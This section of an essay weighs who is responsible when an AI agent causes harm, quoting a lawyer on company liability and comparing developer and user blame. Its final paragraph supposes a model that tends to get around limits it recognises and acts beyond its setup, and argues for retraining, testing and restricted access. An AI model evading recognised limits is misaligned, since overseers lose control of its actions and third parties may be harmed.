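### Who answers under each reading

Companies must answer for an AI agent's actions whether the agent only extends what they set up or acts on its own after they set it to work. Joanna Smykowski, a New York lawyer, told Live Science that she doesn't think a company can avoid responsibility by saying that "the AI acted on its own". Her view is also the more plausible one morally. Philosophers disagree about whether a man manipulated into committing murder is responsible for it, but even if he is, that wouldn't excuse the people who manipulated him.

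The developer won't be liable for every incident, whether the agent acts on its own or only extends what the developer set up. A user who deliberately directs an agent at someone else's server may bear most of the blame, and the developer may have taken every reasonable precaution. Courts would have to look at what each party knew, controlled and could have prevented.

The two readings differ more in what they suggest a responsible company should do next. If an incident came only from a faulty setup, repairing the setup may be enough. If the model tends to get around limits it recognises, the company also has to change its training, test whether the change worked, and restrict the model's access until it has. The evidence from 2026 supports requiring Anthropic and OpenAI to take both sets of measures.
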